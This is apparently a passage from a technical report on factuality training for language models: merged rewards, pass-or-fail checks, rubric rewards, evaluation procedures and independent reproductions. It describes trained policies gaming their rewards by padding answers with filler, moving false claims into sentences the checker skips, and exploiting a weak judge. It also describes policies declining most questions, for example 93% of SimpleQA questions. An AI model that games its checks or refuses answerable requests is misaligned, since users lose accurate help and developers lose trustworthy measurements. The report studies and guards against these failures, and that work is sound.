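| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (chosen) | 61.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.434 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Moving half of the weight to truthfulness raised precision by over 12 points with no loss of recall. Removing the recall reward raised precision by another eight points, but recall fell by more than a third and the LongFact win rate dropped from 94.6% to 49.2%. A preference weight of 0.1 didn't prevent this drop, although it was enough to restore the win rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so a developer can't copy a coefficient from one merged reward to another.

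Li and colleagues also found a case where rewarding more claims helped. When they started from a different version of the model, training on FActScore precision alone gave a LongFact win rate of 29.6%. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised it to 70.3%, and their checklist reward reached 79.3%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a similar bonus had lowered the win rate.

The difference may come from what the answers lacked. Chen and colleagues' precision-only policy was already writing more supported claims than its starting model, so extra ones were likely to be filler. Li and colleagues' precision-only policy had barely raised recall on LongFact (from 0.403 to 0.406), so it had more useful facts left to add. It is therefore worth trying a detail reward when answers leave out relevant facts, and a relevance judge when they include many irrelevant ones.

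*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) trained a policy with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and tried several ways of weighting them. This is a version of the same problem because these aims can compete. Extra information, for example, may make an answer more complete but less relevant. Splitting up the reward didn't reduce overall preference in this experiment. Annotators rated the policy's answers better than those from ordinary preference training in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, even though ordinary training had learned directly from such overall comparisons.

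### Separate pairs or one combined score

Using separate preference pairs avoids putting both rewards on one scale, but it can leave out the conflicts that matter most. Lin and colleagues dropped factuality pairs whose preference grades differed by more than 0.5. If their judge gave the long Varga biography 4 out of 5 and the short one 3, the pair would be dropped from the factuality set. If it remained in the preference set, training on it would favor the long biography, including its eight invented claims.

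The team also tried choosing factuality pairs by a combined score:

preference grade + 5 × precision.

For Varga, this gives the short biography 3 + 5 = 8 and the long one 4 + 3 = 7, so the short one becomes the chosen answer. The weight of 5 makes up for the difference in range, since the grades run from 1 to 5 and precision from 0 to 1. The two scores may still have unequal influence, because their influence depends on how much each one varies among answers to the same prompt.

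| How the team chose factuality pairs | Pairs | Win rate over the preference-only model | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest precision | 3,315 | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| All pairs with a precision gap of at least 0.2 | 5,126 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Highest and lowest combined score | 6,340 | 50.1% | 45.1% |

The three methods performed about equally well. Their win rates differed by less than the margin of error, about 3.5 points, and precision hardly changed. Nearly doubling the number of pairs therefore brought no visible benefit. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that one combined reward could improve both qualities. That matters for reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which need a single score for each answer and can't use two sets of pairs.

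How the preference and factuality pairs are balanced may matter more than whether the two scores are kept separate. When Chen and colleagues chose DPO pairs for precision alone, the resulting policy had a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as with their best merged reward, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The training data had no preference pairs to offset the factuality pairs.

### A pass condition for the whole answer

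Chen, Asai and colleagues instead rely only on the KL term to keep answers useful. Their binary reward, the pass-or-fail check for contradictions described earlier, contains no preference score.

The table compares training on this reward with training on VeriScore precision, which is continuous. A higher AlpacaEval score means an LLM judge preferred more of the answers.

| | Starting model | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
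|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: false claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| 8B: wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| 8B: AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| 4B: false claims in long answers | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| 4B: wrong short answers | 68.7% | 62.2% | 41.9% |
| 4B: AlpacaEval | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |

For the 8B model, the two rewards reduced false claims in long answers by similar amounts, but only the continuous one lowered AlpacaEval performance much. With the binary reward, total claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6 and correct claims from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the roughly 16 claims removed were false.

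The 8B model also learned to decline to answer some short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, it replied "I don't know" 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The reward treats "I don't know" as a pass, whereas the usual reward for short questions gives it no credit.

A binary reward might preserve quality because the formula for the best policy under a KL term multiplies the starting probability of every passing answer by the same factor, exp(1/β). A detailed passing answer therefore stays as likely, relative to a vague passing one, as it was before training. Under a continuous precision reward with β = 0.01, an answer with a precision of 1.00 gains a factor of about 150 over one with 0.95. A policy can gain some of that advantage by adding filler, but filler doesn't help a failing answer pass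 a binary check.

But passing answers tend to be short. Suppose a model writes 4-claim and 20-claim biographies equally often, and each claim has an 80% chance of being correct. The short biographies pass 41% of the time and the long ones 1.2%, so 97% of the passing answers are short. Training that strongly favors passing will therefore shorten answers even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

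Chen, Asai and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem in a test with a KL weight of 0.001. The policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers that passed easily, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising the KL weight to 0.003 prevented this. The main 8B run used 0.001 without collapsing, and the 4B run used 0.003, so no single value is safe for every model. The team also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, which probably helped.

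The binary reward also differs from VeriScore in what it checks, so the team tested three intermediate versions:

- Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score at 50% precision still lowered answer quality.
- Rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted led the policy to write correct but less relevant statements.
- Asking the whole-answer verifier for a grade from 0 to 10 led the policy to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles.

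These results suggest that whole-answer checking and a binary score work best together. They aren't conclusive, because an answer can pass the first version with half its claims unsupported, which is a much weaker condition than having no detected error.

Checking only for contradictions can also miss invented claims about obscure people. The long Varga biography would pass if none of the few pages about Varga contradicted its eight false claims. But the final evaluation required claims to be supported, so replacing contradicted claims with unsupported ones can't by itself explain the large drop in false claims. Most of the people written about in the test had reference documents, and the gain could be smaller for people with almost none.

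### What a stricter pass condition removes

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter condition, passing an answer only if the reference material supported every claim. It also removed the KL term that would have held the policy near its starting model. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, with the counts of supported and unsupported claims calculated from the reported totals and accuracy.

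| | All claims | Claim accuracy | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

In the biographies, where most claims had been false before training, training removed ten unsupported claims and slightly increased the number of supported ones, even though the policy declined about 30% of the requests. On LongFact, where 90% of the claims had been correct before training, it removed three supported claims for every unsupported one. A strict condition therefore removes more true detail when the starting model is accurate. For MiMo-7B, the other model tested, the number of supported claims fell in the biographies too, from 3.8 to 3.1.

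These figures already include a penalty meant to preserve detail. The reward subtracted 0.2 if an answer gave only the bare minimum, 0.1 if it added some relevant information and nothing if it was comprehensive. If a minimal answer passes with probability p and a comprehensive one with probability s, their expected rewards are p − 0.2 and s. The comprehensive answer therefore earns more only if its chance of passing is less than 20 percentage points below the minimal answer's. At the pass rates calculated above, a four-claim biography is about 40 points more likely to pass than a 20-claim one, so the shorter biography still has the higher expected reward.

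In one of two alternatives the team tried, a judge compared the policy's answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one, ignoring accuracy. This hardly increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept choosing the trained policy's shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. If so, most sampled answers earned the same reward, and adding detail did little to raise it.

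The other alternative rewarded the policy for making as many claims as the original model made. Its answers got longer, but its accuracy was the lowest of the three versions on all three benchmarks. Counting claims rewards false ones too, so it directly opposes the factuality reward. Counting only supported claims, or using a checklist of relevant facts, would at least avoid rewarding invented ones.

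Wang, Yang and colleagues also compared their pass-or-fail score with a continuous one, the share of claims that were supported. The continuous score did slightly better on claim accuracy, but the number of error-free answers differed little. Their result does not support the idea that binary scores are better in general. The KL term, the kind of check and the accuracy of the starting model may matter as much as the choice of score.

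### Adding criteria or requiring them together

A weighted sum can also go wrong when it includes many criteria of unequal importance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this in medical advice. An LLM judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the usual reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. The researchers measured appropriateness with separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly stated an emergency referral.

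Training Qwen3-4B on the sum raised its score on the ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria. Under the summed reward, it could make up for burying the most important advice by adding many easy points.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria, and an answer earned a group's reward only if it met every criterion in the group. In a group of three, if the first two criteria each have a 50% chance of being met, meeting the third earns the reward only 25% of the time. If the first two each have a 90% chance, it earns the reward 81% of the time. This rule gives little value to meeting one easy criterion in isolation and much more to completing a group.

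| Reward | Appropriateness | Ordinary criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall grade for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Partial credit and a single overall grade each worked about as well as requiring every criterion to be met, so the researchers don't claim that the strict rule is better. In all three versions, no criterion has its own fixed reward.

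None of the trained policies was as appropriate as the untrained model. The problem also depended on the task, since training on the weighted sum improved appropriateness in creative and other writing. None of the rewards included a factuality checker, so the study offers only an analogy for a merged reward. It suggests judging relevance and accuracy together, for example by counting a supported claim toward the detail level only if it helps answer the question. Correct facts about immigration law would then not count toward the detail level in a biography of Leon Wildes.

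A matched-edit test revealed part of the problem before training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered each reward by less than one point. Grouping stopped rewarding superficial additions but still barely penalized a serious omission, so a developer should test both kinds of edit.

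### Setting the numbers in a pilot

A developer can narrow the choice of rule before a full training run by scoring answers from the starting model.

1. Sample eight answers to each of several hundred prompts, with famous and obscure subjects in separate groups. Calculate how much each reward varies among answers to the same prompt.
2. Count the pairs in which preference and precision favor different answers. If there are few, the choice of rule will matter little at first.
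3. Calculate how often answers pass the proposed factuality check. With eight samples and a pass rate of 10%, 57% of groups contain both a pass and a failure. At 2%, only 15% do, and the pass condition has nothing to teach in the rest.
4. Have people read some of the conflicting pairs and choose the answer they would want the policy to give. Set the weight, threshold or target so that the rule agrees with them as often as possible.
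5. Train briefly with that setting and with values on either side of it. Repeat the first three measurements as the policy changes.

For long biographies, a weighted sum is the easiest starting point because it still distinguishes between answers when all of them contain errors. Chen and colleagues' results support including a relevance judge, and the arithmetic above is a reason to scale the rewards by a fixed spread instead of normalizing each group. A pass condition suits shorter answers, or models that often produce an answer with no detected errors, but it needs a KL term or another protection against empty answers.

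The constraint makes the most sense when a product has a definite accuracy requirement. The automatically adjusted weight needs an upper limit. If the policy can't reach the target because the checker rejects true but obscure claims, the weight will keep rising until the policy stops making them. A persistent shortfall is a reason to inspect the rejected claims before raising the weight further.

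## Judging whether the trained model became more accurate

Training on a merged reward raises that reward, so a better score from the checker used in training is weak evidence that the policy has become more accurate. The policy may have stopped making false claims or moved them into sentences the checker skips, and a final evaluation has to distinguish the two.

### Higher precision with more false claims

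The table shows invented results for one policy's biographies. For simplicity, every claim without support is false.

| Average per biography | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the training checker tests | 20 | 30 |
| Supported / false | 12 / 8 | 21 / 9 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Supported and relevant | 11 | 15 |
| Relevance-filtered precision | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Claims the checker skips | 5 | 10 |
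| True / false | 3 / 2 | 4 / 6 |
| All false claims | 10 | 15 |

Precision rises by ten points even though the number of false claims rises by half. The checker skips four of the five extra false claims. The policy also adds nine supported claims, but five of them are filler, so precision falls when irrelevant claims get no credit.

Even if the developer checked every claim, reporting only the percentage that are false would hide the problem. That percentage falls from 40% to 37.5% because the longer biographies also contain more true claims, but the number of false claims a reader sees rises from 10 to 15.

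### An evaluation procedure

The procedure below is a proposal that combines checks from several studies.

1. Choose test prompts about people who do not appear in the training prompts, with famous and obscure subjects in separate groups. Have the untrained model and the trained policy answer all of them with the same settings.
2. For both models, report supported claims, unsupported claims, relevance-filtered precision, the share of requests declined and the win rate.
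3. Repeat the scoring with a checker, an evidence source and a judge that played no part in training.
4. Have people label the claims in a sample of answers as they would for a gap map, including those that the training checker skipped, without knowing which model wrote each answer.
5. Compare hedging and error rates on checked and skipped claims, before and after training.

The policy became more accurate if false claims per prompt fell among both checked and skipped claims, while the number of relevant true claims held steady. A policy that writes less will lose relevant true claims, and one that pads its answers will score poorly on relevance-filtered precision. The win rate shows whether the answers are still useful. A policy could pass these tests by inventing details that even a patient researcher can't disprove, so annotators should report unresolved claims separately.

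### Why one score is not enough

F1, which combines precision and recall, can rise while precision falls. One baseline in *Only Say What You Know* is Llama-3.1-8B trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. Training raised its average F1 over five benchmarks from 61.5 to 68.0. Nearly all the gain came from recall, which rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, while precision stayed at about 63%. On the hard questions in FACTORY, F1 rose from 54.2 to 61.0 even though precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. These averages suggest that the number of unsupported claims roughly doubled on those questions.

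Declined requests can distort a score even more. Amatya and colleagues tested a released model trained with KnowRL, a method that rewards correct short answers and gives some credit for declining. They used 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. On the questions each model attempted, the trained model's accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 2.0% for the model it started from. But the trained model declined 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2%, and gave only two correct answers, down from nine.

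The same thing can happen with biographies. Suppose a policy has a precision of 0.8 on 50 famous people and 0.4 on 50 obscure ones. If it declines half of the obscure requests after training, its average precision rises from 0.60 to 0.67 without any answer improving. Comparing the original and trained models only on prompts that both answered removes this effect, and the share of requests declined shows how many answers were lost to caution.

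Evaluators also need a rule for scoring answers that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues assigned these answers a precision of zero, which gave one model an overall precision of 10% on a set of factual prompts. Excluding them would have raised its precision to 78%.

### Changing the checker, the evidence and the judge

A real improvement in accuracy should still appear when claims are checked against a different source. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against only the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote long answers, because the article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Two trained models that had scored slightly below the untrained model with web search scored above it with Wikipedia alone.

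Measured accuracy also depends on the judge. Regrading short answers with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of GPT-4o changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. F1@K scores depend on K as well, the number of supported claims that counts as full recall. Switching between reasonable values of K changed the score for identical answers by more than 0.1, so a developer should fix K before comparing models.

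Even an unchanged checker gives slightly different results each time. In one test, two scoring runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. In another, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart, as large as some gains developers hope to detect. Scoring both models in the same session and comparing them prompt by prompt reduces this noise but does not eliminate it.

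### Having people check the claims

Automatic checkers wrongly accept some claims and wrongly reject others, and the two errors are not equally common. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims, using the search results but without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both labeled for web support. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

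The checker's precision is therefore probably too low. If those two rates applied to all claims, then

share supported according to people = 0.35 + 0.62 × measured precision.

A measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%, and a measured gain of ten points to a true gain of about six. This correction is rough because the team balanced its sample across verdict types, and the rates may differ for a policy that has learned to write claims the checker accepts.

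The relevance labels had a similar weakness. Annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but on only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. Relevance-filtered precision is therefore probably too low as well, and a developer should have people read a sample of the removed claims before concluding that a policy pads its answers.

This audit could not find claims the checker had skipped, because all 300 audited claims came from the checker's own list. A stronger checker cannot find them either unless it extracts claims from the original answer.

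Once people have labeled the skipped claims, the developer can compare them with the checked ones. The table adds invented hedging rates to the earlier example.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Checked claims: hedged / false | 20% / 40% | 30% / 30% |
| Skipped claims: hedged / false | 20% / 40% | 10% / 60% |

The policy has become more accurate on claims the checker checks and less accurate on those it skips. Skipped claims may have been less accurate even before training, so a gap between the two is evidence of this change only if it widened during training.

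The developer should also calculate error rates for unhedged claims alone. Otherwise, a model that hedges a false birthday looks as inaccurate as one that states it flatly. A sample of 200 skipped claims from each model is enough to distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 60%, since each has a margin of error of about seven points. Because the list of extracted claims varies between runs, a claim should count as skipped only if the checker misses it in repeated runs.

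### Five methods retested

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for making language models more factual. They matched each method's original setup as closely as they could, but no method reproduced completely.

| Method | What training rewards | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME (Lin and colleagues) | Preferred answers and precise answers | Biography precision 47.9%, win rate 51.2% | 54.2%, 37.7% |
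| FactAlign | Factual answers and factual sentences | F1 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points when retrained |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with credit for declining | SimpleQA accuracy 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% (released model) |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | Precision and a judge's verdict | Biography precision 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, given an estimate of what the model knows | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

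FLAME still improved factuality, but by less than published. Its biographies were 2.6 points more precise than those of a model trained on preference alone, compared with 5.6 points in the original work. But it won only 37.7% of comparisons with that model, so the claim that FLAME improved factuality without reducing helpfulness did not hold. The team fully trained a 70-billion-parameter model, as in the original work, but had to replace two unreleased reward models and a retired judge. It could not tell how much each replacement affected the win rate.

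FactAlign's released model came closest to passing the procedure above. On 190 prompts, unsupported claims per answer fell from 14.7 to 12.0, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The gain held when Wikipedia replaced web search. But nobody reviewed the claims that the checker skipped, and the comparison did not include a win rate.

The team retrained FactAlign on a smaller model without the general preference data that the original method mixed in, and F1 fell. The answers became shorter, from 705 to 593 words, but not more cautious. Claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

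The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of the five methods and gave the resulting models the same tests. In the next table, the claim counts and precision come from 490 biographies, and the last two columns come from short questions.

| | Supported / unsupported claims | Precision | Relevance-filtered precision | SimpleQA questions declined | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
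| Untrained model | 12.0 / 15.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 / 12.9 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 / 15.4 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 / 18.5 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 10.1 / 15.3 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.2 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

None of the methods gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision only because its biographies averaged three words. Its training data consisted of short answers, so it learned to write only short answers. Chen and colleagues' reward produced a small but statistically significant gain of 0.017 in relevance-filtered F1 on biographies, but this gain disappeared when the team chose a different K.

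The SimpleQA results show the same problem as the invented example. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward answered 5.2% of the questions correctly, up from 3.4%. But it also attempted far more of them, so the share it answered incorrectly rose from 15.4% to 53.4%. The model already behaved this way after the supervised training that came before reinforcement learning, so the reward did not cause the change.

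Filler, meaning claims that were supported but irrelevant, appeared in between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies for each method that answered at length. Asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, a model trained with Chen and colleagues' precision reward said that it had no information, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. That answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the reward.

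It is less clear that training caused the filler. The relevance filter removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model and 1.1 from the model trained with the full reward. The reward favors filler, as the Suarez answer shows, but this short training run did not add any on average.

The common benchmark is also a weak test of what full training could do. The team trained small adapters, which add new weights to a model instead of changing all the existing ones. They ran each method only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They trained Chen and colleagues' method for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its reward hardly rose. Across the methods, long-answer precision changed by less than three points between the supervised stage and the final training stage that followed it.

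*Only Say What You Know* found larger changes when it retrained two of the methods this report describes. On biographies, Chen and colleagues' reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision from 41.4% to 44.2% and its recall from 60.7% to 76.0%, but it slightly lowered precision for two of the three Qwen3 models trained with it. The reproduction therefore shows that the published gains are hard to recover with a smaller budget, but it doesn't show that the methods can't work.

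### Comparing the training judge with stronger judges

A developer can look for exploitation of the reward during training. The best evidence comes from rubric rewards, which contain no factuality checker, so the results apply to merged rewards only by analogy.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The training judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same criteria. The panel's grades never affected training.

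The team then calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / all newly credited criteria.

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not at the previous check, and each is weighted as in the rubric. If the judge newly accepts 40 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 16 of them, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits shows what the policy is learning now and excludes errors the judge was already making about the untrained model.

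With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The training reward rose in all four runs, so the developer could not have used it to detect a problem.

The damage also showed up on HealthBench, an outside test that grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316.

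Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with newer models. Every 20 steps, they had the training judge and a stronger one grade answers to questions from outside the training set, and they recorded four measures:

- the stronger judge's score
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects
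- the training reward on the full rubric.

For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising and reached 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 22 points from its peak by step 600.

A large gap between the two judges' scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient. But a constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge could still be wrong in a way that changes with the policy's style, so Yang and colleagues also read the answers, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

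The paper's title method removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step, so no single trick earns reward every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The peak scores on medical questions were nearly the same, at 31.2% and 31.5%. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would therefore have worked about as well for those questions, if the developer was measuring the stronger judge's score.

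The overclaim fraction is easy to adapt to a merged reward. A stronger checker retests the claims that the training checker accepted, and the developer tracks the share it rejects. This would catch a birthday that passed because the evidence was about another Ilse Varga. The developer still needs to review a sample of whole answers separately, because the retest would miss an invented remark that the training checker never extracted.

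The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, which is affordable to run every 20 steps but not on every training answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers and compared the probabilities the policy gave those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric requires, the two probabilities move closer together.

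In all four runs, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. However, it shows only when to stop training, not which claims are false. A developer with a claim checker but no rubric would have to write a rubric to use this measure.

### Winning on the rubric and losing on quality

A more accurate judge does not help if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric. When judging overall quality without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

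| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

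Much as in the invented biographies at the start of this section, answers to the same prompt tended to contain more incorrect claims as they met more of the criteria for including something (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not change (−0.01). A developer who tracked only the error rate would have missed the increase in incorrect claims.

The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the loss. They required the judging models to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the untrained model's shorter answers. A developer should write such instructions before seeing any results and have people judge some of the same pairs.

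### When to stop a run

The table lists signs that should interrupt training. The two-checkpoint rule is a suggestion and not a tested threshold.

| Warning sign | Where it has appeared | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger checker's score falls at two checkpoints in a row while the training reward rises | Rubric training with a weak judge | Stop and return to the best earlier checkpoint |
| The stronger checker rejects a growing share of newly accepted claims | Rubric training with a weak judge | Stop and repair the training checker |
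| False skipped claims become more common while false checked claims become rarer | Predicted for merged rewards, not yet measured | Stop and extend the checker to the skipped claims |
| The policy declines many more requests | KnowRL with the released settings | Stop and recalculate the reward for declining |
| Answers follow one template or all reach the length limit | Late rubric training on science questions | Pause and read a sample |
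| Judges without the rubric begin to prefer the untrained model | Rubric training on medical questions | Pause and find out what the reward leaves out |

Refusals can increase quickly during training. In one KnowRL run by Amatya and colleagues, the policy declined 1% of questions in the first fifth of training, 16% in the second and 85% in the third. This happened because the reward favored declining whenever an answer's probability p of being right was below two-thirds. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1 and declining earned 1, so answering had an expected reward of 3p − 1. Refusals stayed near 0.2% in another run with the same kind of reward but a lower learning rate, so no one could have predicted the collapse from the formula alone.

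A single low score is not a good reason to stop training, because scores for the same model can differ by more than a point when the scoring is repeated. Waiting to score a second checkpoint on the same prompts adds little delay. The exception is a sudden change that is obvious from a few answers, such as the model refusing every prompt.

The checker used to decide when to stop training should not also produce the final accuracy score. A 600-step run checked every 20 steps has 30 checkpoints, and the highest score among them will be partly luck. The developer therefore needs to set aside some prompts, and preferably a second checker, to use only after choosing the checkpoint.
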